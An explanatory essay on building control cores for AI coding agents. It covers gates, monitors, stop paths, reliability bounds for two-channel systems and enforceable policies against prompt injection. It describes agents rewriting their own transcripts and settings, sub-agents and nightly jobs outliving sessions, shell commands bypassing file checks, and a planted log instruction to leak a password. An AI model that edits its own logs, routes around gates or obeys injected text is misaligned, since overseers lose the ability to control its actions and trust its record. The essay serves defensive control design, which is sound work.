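# Minimal and integrated control cores for AI agents: where to put oversight and shutdown

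## Agents, harnesses and the functions of a control core

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses actions, one after another, to carry out a task a person has given it. Because those actions change files, send messages and spend money, the people who run an agent need ways to limit it, watch it and stop it. The agent's control core is the set of components that must work correctly for them to do so.

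A designer can build that core as a small piece of hand-written software, separate from the agent, and have people inspect every line of it. The designer can also leave the same work to the model, to the agent's own process, or to a second model that checks the first. Most real systems do some of each. The dispute is over how much of each to use, and the answer may differ between control functions.

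### How an agent acts

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained neural network that produces the agent's text and chooses its actions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, describes a language model in isolation as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The model can affect things outside itself only through the harness, the ordinary software around it that carries out its tool calls and holds its permissions.

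Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, which may be hundreds of calls later.

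In each cycle, software can inspect the action the model requests and refuse it before the harness performs it. This check is convenient but incomplete, because a single approved shell command can start other programs whose actions never pass through the loop. The cycle also has a built-in weakness, which security researchers call prompt injection. Tool output goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell them apart, so a sentence planted in a web page or log file can change what the model requests next.

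*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists control as one of the necessary conditions for a harness, and classes a program without it as an assistant or pipeline. Since every harness has some control under this definition, a buyer learns much more from where the controls are than from whether they exist.

### A coding agent with a credential

Suppose a small company runs a coding agent on a developer's machine. The agent has a shell, a tool that runs any command the developer could type. It works in a repository, the folder that holds the company's source code, with a copy on a hosting service. It holds one cloud credential, a secret key that lets programs start and delete machines and storage in the company's cloud account. It has started two sub-agents, which are model-and-harness loops working under the main one. One searches the code and the other runs the tests. The agent has also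 scheduled a job that reruns the tests every night and starts the agent again if they fail. The developer is the operator, the person with authority to run, stop and restart all of this.

Li and colleagues surveyed five widely used agents and found shell access, sub-agents and scheduled execution at least partly documented in all five. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who launched the agent.

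The example includes sub-agents and a scheduled job because they complicate every control. In Li and colleagues' tests, sub-agents had the same permissions as the agent that started them, and a scheduled task persisted after the session that created it ended. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, aborting a parent agent also aborts its sub-agents, but aborting a sub-agent leaves the parent running. It also reports that the harness suppresses permission prompts for sub-agents working in the background, so a control that relies on asking the developer does not work for them.

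### The functions of control

The gate is the check that allows or refuses an action the agent requests, before the action takes effect. One such action is a git push, which copies code from the developer's machine to a server. The gate can be a person or a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records that Claude Code asked for the user's permission before it ran shell commands or edited files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans have, since August 2026, sent each tool call through a trained classifier by default.

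A monitor watches the agent's conduct and decides when someone or something should intervene. Unlike a gate, it can assess actions as a group, which matters because forty commands may each look harmless and still together move a customer database out of the company. In practice the two functions overlap. Claude Code's harness returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the counter that tracks those blocks is a very small monitor.

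The stop path is everything between the order to stop and the end of the agent's effects on the world. For the company's agent, it includes the main loop, both sub-agents, every process the shell has started, the nightly job, and any cloud machine started with the credential. Closing the terminal window stops only some of these.

The agent should also stop in a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave the system without its causing harm. A database halfway through a format conversion is probably not in a safe state. The control core therefore needs a fallback, a procedure that takes the system from whatever state it is in to a safe one. Designers also have to choose what happens when a control component itself breaks. A fail-closed design blocks every action while the gate is missing, faulty or returns an uncertain result. The opposite design lets actions through, so work continues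 without the gate's protection.

People use the operator's controls to give orders to the core and change its settings. These controls raise the question of whose orders should take priority, because the person at the keyboard may not be the person who ought to decide. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes several layers of settings, of which the only one that individual users cannot switch off is the managed policy, set by the organisation.

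The last function of a control core is to keep a log of what the agent did. In an operating system, the kernel, the privileged program at its centre, writes the audit log, and the programs being audited cannot change it. Coding agents mostly write their own logs. Li and colleagues showed that two of the three agents they tested could rewrite their own transcripts when running without permission checks, so an investigator would have to rely on a record that the agent under investigation could have altered.

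### What has to be trusted

In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the set of all hardware and software whose failure could break a guarantee. Its extent depends on the guarantee and on the permissions the system has been given. Suppose the guarantee is that the company's agent will never delete cloud storage. If the agent's credential doesn't permit deletion, the guarantee depends on the cloud provider's access system and on whoever issued the credential, and the model and harness are not part of the trusted computing base. If the credential does permit deletion, the guarantee depends on the gate, on every route around the gate being closed, and perhaps on the model's behavior.

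The standard test for such components dates from a planning study for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the threat a legitimate user of a shared computer who writes programs to seize control of it. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, since it has permission to be there and can run arbitrary programs. Anderson's remedy begins with a table. Each row is a subject (a user or program), each column an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. For the company's agent, one cell might allow the searching sub-agent to read the repository and do nothing else to it. A reference monitor checks every access against the table, and the mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements:

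- The programs it governs cannot tamper with it.
- It operates on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system switched that confinement off while working on the program's behalf, so the check did not always operate. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine completely.

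Coding agents face much the same dilemma. The file tool in a harness may block writes outside the repository, and that check is short and readable, but a shell command can write to the same place without going through it. If the safeguard is that the model won't issue such a command, then the check is the model itself, with its billions of learned parameters.

Li and colleagues apply Anderson's criteria to current defences. Rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the model's input) fail all three. Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs before a tool call, meet the criteria for tampering and coverage but only partly meet the one for verification. A sandbox, which uses the operating system to confine the agent's programs, meets all three. These ratings rest mostly on argument, and the sandbox's looks generous. Its rules may fit on a page, but the operating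 system's kernel enforces them, and the kernels in everyday use are far larger than the program Anderson thought too big to check.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argue that designers should keep a protection mechanism as small and simple as they can, a principle they call economy of mechanism. Their reason is that most software errors are noticed because something stops working, but an error that opens an unwanted path of access goes unnoticed in normal use because ordinary users never try the path. Finding it requires reading the code line by line, which is feasible only when there is not much code. Anderson similarly points out that "tiger teams", attackers hired to test a system, can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the security of the system is still unknown.

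Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves closer scrutiny. They also thought that focusing too narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could create false confidence in the whole system. Anderson's scheme relies on the system identifying its users correctly and on the hardware working, so even a flawless access check would do little to protect the company from a thief who has the developer's password.

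### Small, separate, learned

A component can be small, separate or learned in almost any combination, but arguments about control cores often treat these three properties as one. A component is small if people can inspect all of it, separate if the agent cannot alter or bypass it, and learned if its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

| Component | Small | Separate | Learned |
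|---|---|---|---|
| Path check in the harness's own file tool | yes | no | no |
| Guard model that reviews each tool call | no | yes | yes |
| Operating-system sandbox, kernel included | no | yes | no |
| Compact classifier, run elsewhere, that flags suspicious commands | yes | yes | yes |
| The model's own corrigibility | no | no | yes |
| Short program that holds the cloud credential and forwards only listed requests | yes | yes | no |

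Corrigibility, in the fifth row, means an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. The last row is a minimal core, which from here on means one that is small, separate from the agent, written by hand and open to full inspection. Integrated control means control functions placed in the model, in the agent's own process or in another large learned component. The path check in the first row is integrated by this definition, even though it is short.

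The compact classifier might have only a few thousand learned numbers, but reading them would not tell anyone which commands it will let through, so its small size is less useful than it would be in ordinary code. Guard models are only partly separate from the agent. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) inferred from the documentation that the auto mode classifier then appeared to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a full general-purpose language model. It runs apart from the agent, but Li and colleagues point out that some of the text it reads was written by the agent.

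A rule in the prompt is the most misleading case. Only the model puts it into effect, yet it looks like a minimal control because it is one line long and a person wrote it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* classes an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. Codex CLI has both. Its harness confines the shell tool in a sandbox and also inserts a description of that sandbox into the prompt. The description only advises the model, and the shell would stay confined without it. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds have to enforce their own limits.

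### The two positions

One view is that controls must lie outside any component that is trained or can be persuaded. Li and colleagues argue that a rule in the prompt shares a channel with the untrusted text it is supposed to govern, and that this text can override the rule however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Craft to Kernel*, apply this view in Arbiter-K, a system that treats the model as an untrusted generator of proposals. A rule-based kernel checks each proposal against fixed permissions and budgets, and tracks whether it derives from untrusted data. The kernel blocks any proposed payment above the limit, for example. This design is attractive because its guarantee would hold even if the model were replaced or its training had gone wrong unnoticed.

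The rival view is that only a capable learned component can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Anthropic's main example is a git push, which is routine when the code goes to the team's private repository but a leak when it goes to a public one. Another is a command that resets a repository, which is harmless if the developer has saved everything but otherwise destroys a day's work. Fixed rules also take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Asking a person is another option, but Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it interprets as a sign of reflexive clicking.

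Both sides claim a little too much. Ordinary software can check whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work, and Anthropic's harness now does this and passes the results to the classifier. The learned component is useful for questions that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether a particular file is confidential or whether the developer's request really covered an action. A rule that allows an agent to push code will also allow some pushes it should block. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, the rule-based kernel intercepted between 76% and 95% of unsafe actions, far more than the built-in defences they compared it with, but it missed the other 5% to 24%.

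The two positions are also closer than their slogans suggest. Claude Code applies its hand-written permission rules before the classifier, and Anthropic concedes that classification does not eliminate risk and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Li and colleagues call placement outside the model necessary but not sufficient. The two sides seem to disagree about what should happen after a learned component wrongly allows something. A wrongly allowed deletion command only produces an error message if the company's credential cannot delete storage, but if the credential can, there may be nothing else to prevent the data from being lost.

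## Why a small, separate component can be trusted further

If the company's credential can delete storage, the safety of the data depends on the gate, so the company needs to estimate how often the gate allows a deletion it should block. It can do this by testing the gate many times and counting the mistakes. Such tests provide most of the available evidence about a large learned gate. If the gate is short and hand-written, people can also read all of it and perhaps prove something about it, and the case for minimal cores depends largely on how much that extra evidence is worth.

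### What clean tests can show

Suppose testers send a gate n dangerous requests, drawn independently and at random, and it blocks them all. If the gate's true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A claim of at most one failure in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of at most one in a million takes about three million. If the gate fails once, the one-in-a-million claim takes about 4.7 million trials.

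Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different method. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, their formula gives only a 10% chance of another 9,000. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the system run that long without one, which would take more than 100,000 years.

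Testing many copies of a system at once helps less than one might hope. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear. Fixing bugs along the way does not help much either, because frequent bugs surface early and leave the rare ones behind. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs in one experimental program and calculated that 23 would have to be removed before it met the target, and that the last would take some 340,000 years to appear. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

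A gate for a coding agent is easier to test, because it doesn't have to meet aircraft standards and each check is quick. At ten trials a second, three million trials take three and a half days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing has shifted the difficulty. The main doubt now is whether the test equipment is reliable, and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if each answer was right, is too. For the company's gate, someone has to know the right answer to three million requests.

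The test requests also have to resemble the ones the gate will meet in use. A failure rate applies to a program in a particular environment, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry it over to another. Prompt injection makes this much worse, because an attacker searches for a request that the gate gets wrong instead of drawing requests at random. A rate of one in a million on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of how well the gate will withstand a determined attacker. Any change to the gate, including retraining a guard model, also puts the old test record in doubt, because it can introduce a new fault of any size.

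### What a proof adds

A proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including the ones an attacker would pick. The best-known example in working system software is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that the C code meets its formal specification. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, and a proof-checking program verified each step. It took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, while designing and writing the kernel took roughly two. If effort grew only in proportion to code, a proof for a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years.

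The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that about 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct, and that the hardware behaved as described. Later work reduced what had to be assumed by checking the compiled program on some processors, but a flaw in the chip can still break the guarantee.

Nobody could do the same for a guard model at present, both because of its size and because there is no formal definition of "harmless command" to verify it against. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems whose designers planned for it, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of components with simple interactions. A control core with a dozen special cases and three configuration files may already be too complex for such analysis, even if it has few lines of code.

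Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof can contain a mistake, and that once someone finds it, the product's true failure rate might be anything from very low to very high. They also warned that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. With seL4 that looks too pessimistic, though 20 person-years is still a lot of work for 8,700 lines.

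### Why two failure rates don't multiply

A small component cannot make the judgements that a learned one can, so the natural proposal is to use both. Engineers faced much the same choice at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). The primary system is software of about 100,000 lines, which also tests its own hardware and manages the spares. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of errors, so the requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands (occasions when the system ought to act). The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less, and needs no software to work.

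The protection system as a whole needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, or one in ten million. A secondary system that failed once in ten thousand demands would achieve this if it failed independently of the primary system. In general, two systems don't fail independently, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, and each of two systems misses a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each system then fails once in a thousand demands, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But they fail together once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often, even if their misses among the hard demands are unrelated.

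The general formula is

P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where pfd is a channel's probability of failure on demand and θ is its chance of failing on one particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two channels, A and B, find the same demands difficult. For two guard models from different companies it could well be large, since a command hidden inside an encoded string is awkward for both.

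Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far more simultaneous errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Such tests can refute independence, but they can't establish it for systems that must be very reliable. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and simultaneous errors occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no simultaneous errors, and anyone who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

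### The bound for a possibly perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the probability that the simple channel, B, can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call the probability that there is at least one demand B gets wrong pnp_B, for "probability of not being perfect". Perfection here means only that B never commits the critical failure, so other defects, such as a badly formatted log, don't count.

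The derivation is short. The system fails only when A and B both fail on the same demand. A perfect B never does, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pfd_A × pnp_B

The last line can multiply pfd_A by the probability that B is imperfect because B's imperfection is fixed before any demand arrives. If pfd_A is already known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere gives no further information about whether A will fail on the present demand. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be wrong, because a demand on which B fails is probably a hard one, and A is more likely to fail on it too.

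For the company, A might be a classifier that reviews each tool call, and B might be the short program that holds the cloud credential. If A misses one dangerous request in a thousand, and B has a one in a hundred chance of having a flaw, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

The derivation depends on B being separate. If the agent can edit B, or can find a second copy of the credential in a forgotten file, then even a perfect B no longer prevents the failure, and the derivation fails at its second step. Littlewood and Rushby likewise want as little machinery as possible linking the two channels.

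The bound also remains useful against an attacker. Someone who has found requests that always get past A has in effect raised pfd_A to 1, so the bound becomes pnp_B, or 0.01. That is the maximum probability that B contains a flaw at all, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. There is therefore at least a 99% chance that no number of attempts will get past B. A failure rate measured on random requests gives no comparable assurance.

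### Coverage

All this assumes that B's rules cover every dangerous case, and they hardly ever will. A ban on deleting storage fits in a line of code, whereas a ban on leaking confidential files does not. Suppose the rules cover a fraction c of dangerous requests, and A fails equally often on all of them. In the covered cases the Littlewood–Rushby bound applies. In the others A is on its own. The combined bound is

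c × pfd_A × pnp_B + (1 − c) × pfd_A

With 60% coverage, this is 0.000006 + 0.0004, or about 0.0004, forty times the figure for full coverage. With 90% coverage, it is 0.000009 + 0.0001, or about 0.00011.

| Share of dangerous cases that B's rules cover | Bound with pnp_B = 0.01 | Bound if B were certainly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.000406 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 0.000109 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
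| 100% | 0.00001 | 0 |

Below about 99% coverage, the uncovered cases add more to the bound than B's possible flaws do. A team at 60% coverage that spends a year proving B correct will lower the bound by less than 2%. Spending that year extending the rules to 90% coverage would lower it by almost three quarters, if the longer program is still simple enough to justify the same pnp_B. Gaps this large are plausible, judging by what Wen and colleagues' rule-based kernel missed.

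The assumption that A fails equally often everywhere is probably too optimistic. Requests that are hard to describe in a rule may well be the ones a classifier is more likely to get wrong. If all of A's failures fell in the cases B doesn't cover, B would contribute nothing and the failure rate would be A's own, one in a thousand. Even if they didn't, an attacker would target those cases.

### Shared causes

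Two channels can also fail together because they share something. A gate and a monitor on one machine both stop when it loses power. Two checks that use the same library to interpret shell commands will both get a command wrong if the library does. If both rely on the same outdated record of whether a repository is private, both will approve the leak. And if one engineer wrote both from a single list of forbidden actions, both will lack any action the engineer forgot to list.

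Engineers call these common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby handle them with a separate term C, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels at once:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd_A × pnp_B

In the worked example, C is 10⁻⁵, the smallest value that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming. With the same 0.001 and 0.01 as before, the result is about 0.00002, twice the earlier bound. Improving either channel further would then achieve little, because C would remain. A C of 10⁻⁵ is also hard to reconcile with Sizewell B's target of 10⁻⁷. A primary system at 10⁻³ and a secondary one with a pnp of 10⁻⁴ could reach that target only if C were at least a hundred times smaller than the guidance would accept. C is likely to be far larger for two checks inside one harness than for a pair of reactor shutdown systems.

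The extreme case of sharing is a safety check that is part of the program it checks. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, worked this way. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices that stopped the beam if the machine was in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died. One fault caused the software to miss a change when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. Another caused it to skip a safety check whenever a one-byte counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass.

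The Therac-20's software also contained the first of these faults, but its interlocks caught it, and the usual result was a blown fuse. Because the interlocks hid the fault, years of apparently normal use did not show that the machine's code was safe. Few historical cases come closer than these two machines to a controlled comparison between a system with a separate channel and one without. The comparison has no bearing on learned components, since the Therac-25's code was all hand-written.

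Sizewell B kept its second channel, but operating experience there cannot show much about how reliable the two channels are together. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, suggest that a reactor protection system might face two demands a year over a 50-year life. A hundred demands without a failure would support a claimed probability of failure on demand of about 3%.

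### Where pnp_B could come from

The weak point of the argument is the value of pnp_B. If many teams of similar skill built B by the same process, pnp_B would be the share of their programs that contained a flaw, but nobody gets to see those other programs. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, extensively analyzed channel, but they admit that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities.

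A track record would help, but it would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, someone with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying a pnp_B of 0.01 this way takes 98 earlier components of the same kind, all known to be flawless. Data on proofs would also help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In ordinary programming, 21 of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions failed at least once in testing, though this is a poor guide to what careful work can achieve.

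Clean tests turn out to be surprisingly weak evidence of perfection. A program that passes ten million trials may be perfect, or it may fail once in a billion, and the trials can't tell these apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate below some tiny threshold ε. They choose ε so that a failure during the system's whole life would be unlikely. For the reactor's hundred demands, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure. A gate that faces a million dangerous requests would need about 10⁻⁸. With pnqp_B as the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

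P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pnqp_B) + pfd_A × pnqp_B

If ε is one in a million and the other numbers stay as before, this comes to 0.000011, so the weaker claim worsens the result only slightly. It also lets the assessor learn from tests. In one of their illustrations, the assessor starts from a 22% chance that a program built this way is perfect. Going from 100,000 clean tests to ten million leaves the upper bound on the probability of imperfection at 76%, but lowers the bound on the probability that the program isn't quasi-perfect from 74% to about 0.014%.

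However, ten million clean tests is more than the 3/n rule requires for a direct claim of one in a million. A higher starting point reduces the number of tests needed. An assessor who starts at 90%, because people have read and analysed all of the code, gets the bound below 5% after only 1,000 clean tests. Most of the assurance comes from inspection and proof, which are possible only because B is small.

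The value of pnp_B is uncertain, but a tenfold error would matter only to a team whose rules already cover nearly everything. If the true value were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the bound would rise from 0.00011 to 0.00019 at 90% coverage and barely move at 60%. Patching is a bigger threat to B's claim to perfection. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if final testing or verification reveals a flaw in B, that claim is lost and the whole channel must be replaced. A gate that gets a new exception every week can therefore never claim perfection.

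### Needless shutdowns

If either channel can stop the system, either can also stop it for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby add up the risk from both kinds of error:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × d × (C + pfd_A × pnp_B) + c_A × F_A + c_B × F_B × q_B

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed danger, and d is the rate at which dangers arise. F_A is the rate of needless shutdowns from A, and c_A is the cost of each. F_B is the rate of needless shutdowns from B if it has a flaw that causes them, q_B is the probability that it has such a flaw, and c_B is the cost of each shutdown. Only the first term shrinks when dangers are rare. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one, a gate that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand will interrupt the work ten times for each dangerous request.

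Littlewood and Rushby analyse a simple monitor that raises an alarm about a complex working channel, in systems that must keep running and may respond to an alarm by switching to a backup controller. For missed dangers, a one in a thousand probability that the monitor is imperfect (its pnp) already reduces the risk a great deal. For false alarms, they suggest a pnp nearer one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm or tests have shown that even a flawed monitor would seldom raise one.

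An American Airlines flight in May 1997 shows how dangerous a false alarm can be. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

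That monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. The mistake was in the rule, so no proof of its code would have helped. Littlewood and Rushby explain that code can be perfect with respect to a property, but how well the property fits the danger it stands for varies from case to case, so that fit has a failure rate. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter that works from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, adds that what software is intended to do always remains partly informal. For that part, people still have to rely on testing and the 3/n rule.

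Designers can still choose better properties for a monitor to check. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a monitor that checks how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, a property that comes from the safety requirements of the whole aircraft. It would have raised the alarm hours earlier, with little risk of false alarms.

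The company could make the same mistake with its credential program. Suppose someone correctly proves that the program never forwards a request to delete storage. That rules out one way of losing the data, but if the program forwards requests to write files, the agent can still overwrite every file with an empty one.

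## The gate: checking actions before they take effect

Even with a perfect list of forbidden requests, a gate can fail if it misreads a request or attributes it to the wrong agent, or if the harness carries out something other than what the gate approved. Each step between the request and the action therefore adds to the trusted computing base.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the developer asks the company's agent to email a summary of last night's test failures to an outside contractor. The model replies with the name of the mail tool, a recipient and a body. The harness converts this text into a structured call and passes it to the gate. The company has to trust the conversion code, because if the gate and the mail tool interpret the text differently, the gate will check one message and the tool will send another. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that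 removes part of this risk. The agent refers to stored values by a label, and the gate fetches the values itself, so the agent can't submit the summary for checking and then send the full log.

Next, the gate has to identify where a request comes from, which may be the main agent, a sub-agent or the nightly job. These ought to have different permissions, but in the coding agents that Li and colleagues examined, they all act as the developer. The company could give each its own key, but the keys would have to stay secret. Under all three harnesses that Li and colleagues tested, a process could read API keys held by another process of the same user.

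The gate then looks up the rules for this caller and this tool. Agenra keeps two lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's limits, and the call must fall within both. At this step, the company relies on whoever wrote the rules and on the agent being unable to change them. With permission checks switched off, each of the three agents could write to its own settings file, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the changed settings took effect.

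The gate decides by applying the rules to facts such as the recipient, the origin of the message body and the number of messages already sent. Some rules, such as a ban on deployments until a certain date, also depend on the time. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, so a gate with such a rule needs a clock that the agent can't influence.

If the gate approves the call, the program that runs it must carry out exactly that call. Only the gate should be able to reach the program that sends mail, because an agent that also has the mail password could send mail even after the gate refuses. The tool must also have no effects beyond those in its description. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a deletion tool had more effects than its registration listed, and the gate allowed an undeclared deletion. Agenra deducts each call from the agent's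 quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the quota if the call fails, because a message may have been sent even if the tool returned an error.

Finally, the gate records what it allowed. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) use a log with two signatures, one from the gate and one made with a key that only the operator holds. Someone who takes over the gate can still approve harmful actions, but can't produce a log that passes an outside check. The operator must also be trusted, and Dobrin and Chmiel accept that their design cannot stop an operator who signs a malicious policy.

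### What watching and refusing can enforce

A gate of this kind has only the history of the run so far, and all it can do is refuse. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. His monitor watches a program one step at a time and halts it when the next step would break the policy. It has no access to the program's code, and no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Any policy it enforces must meet three conditions:

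- Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone, and not on a comparison with other possible runs.
- Once part of a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every unacceptable run breaks the policy after a finite number of steps.

Let P(σ) mean that run σ is acceptable, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. The last two conditions together then require that

if P(σ) is false, there is some i such that P(σ[..i]τ) is false for every continuation τ.

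Computer scientists call these policies safety properties. Meeting these conditions is necessary but not sufficient for enforcement, since the monitor must also be able to observe and prevent the relevant steps. A gate that can hold actions and release them later can enforce some policies beyond these.

Schneider represents enforceable policies as automata, and one of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read certain files. The company could use the same rule, which needs only two states:

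| State | Agent reads a secret | Agent sends an outside message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | allow, move to Exposed | allow | allow |
| Exposed | allow | refuse | allow |

This takes one bit of memory and a few lines of code. Suppose the agent opens a file containing the database password, then reads a log file with a planted instruction to post the password to a website. The gate blocks the post. Rewording the instruction makes no difference, because the gate never reads it.

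Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gave a machine-checked proof of a theorem about a closely related rule. Under that rule, once the agent reads untrusted content, the gate permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same gate but never obeys untrusted text. He shows that an attacker who sees the content and order of messages can learn no more from the real agent than from the reference agent. The theorem assumes that the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, that each injection causes a single call, and that the schedule on which the model obeys injections is fixed in advance.

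Dongol also shows that the timing of the withdrawal matters. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret. If the gate withdraws the mail tool after both reads, an injected call can send the secret first. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads protects the new secret but not private data left in memory from an earlier session. To protect both, the gate must withdraw the tool before the agent reads the email. The company's automaton has a similar weakness, because it starts in the Clean state even if the agent's notes from yesterday contain a password.

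The rule also blocks messages it should allow. Suppose the agent had to read the password to reproduce a bug. It has now fixed the bug, and the developer asks it to tell the contractor that the fix is live. The message contains nothing secret, but the gate refuses it because the automaton is in the Exposed state. Dongol points out that his criterion does not measure this kind of loss, since a gate that refuses every call satisfies it. The company could send the message from a fresh session or let the developer approve it. It could also track which values derive from the password, so that the gate would refuse only messages built from them.

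Some useful policies fail Schneider's conditions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. No single step violates this policy, because the agent may still deal with an open ticket as long as it is running. A gate could stop the agent from declaring itself finished, but it can't make the agent deal with the ticket. A deadline would make the breach detectable, but stopping the agent at the deadline would leave the ticket open.

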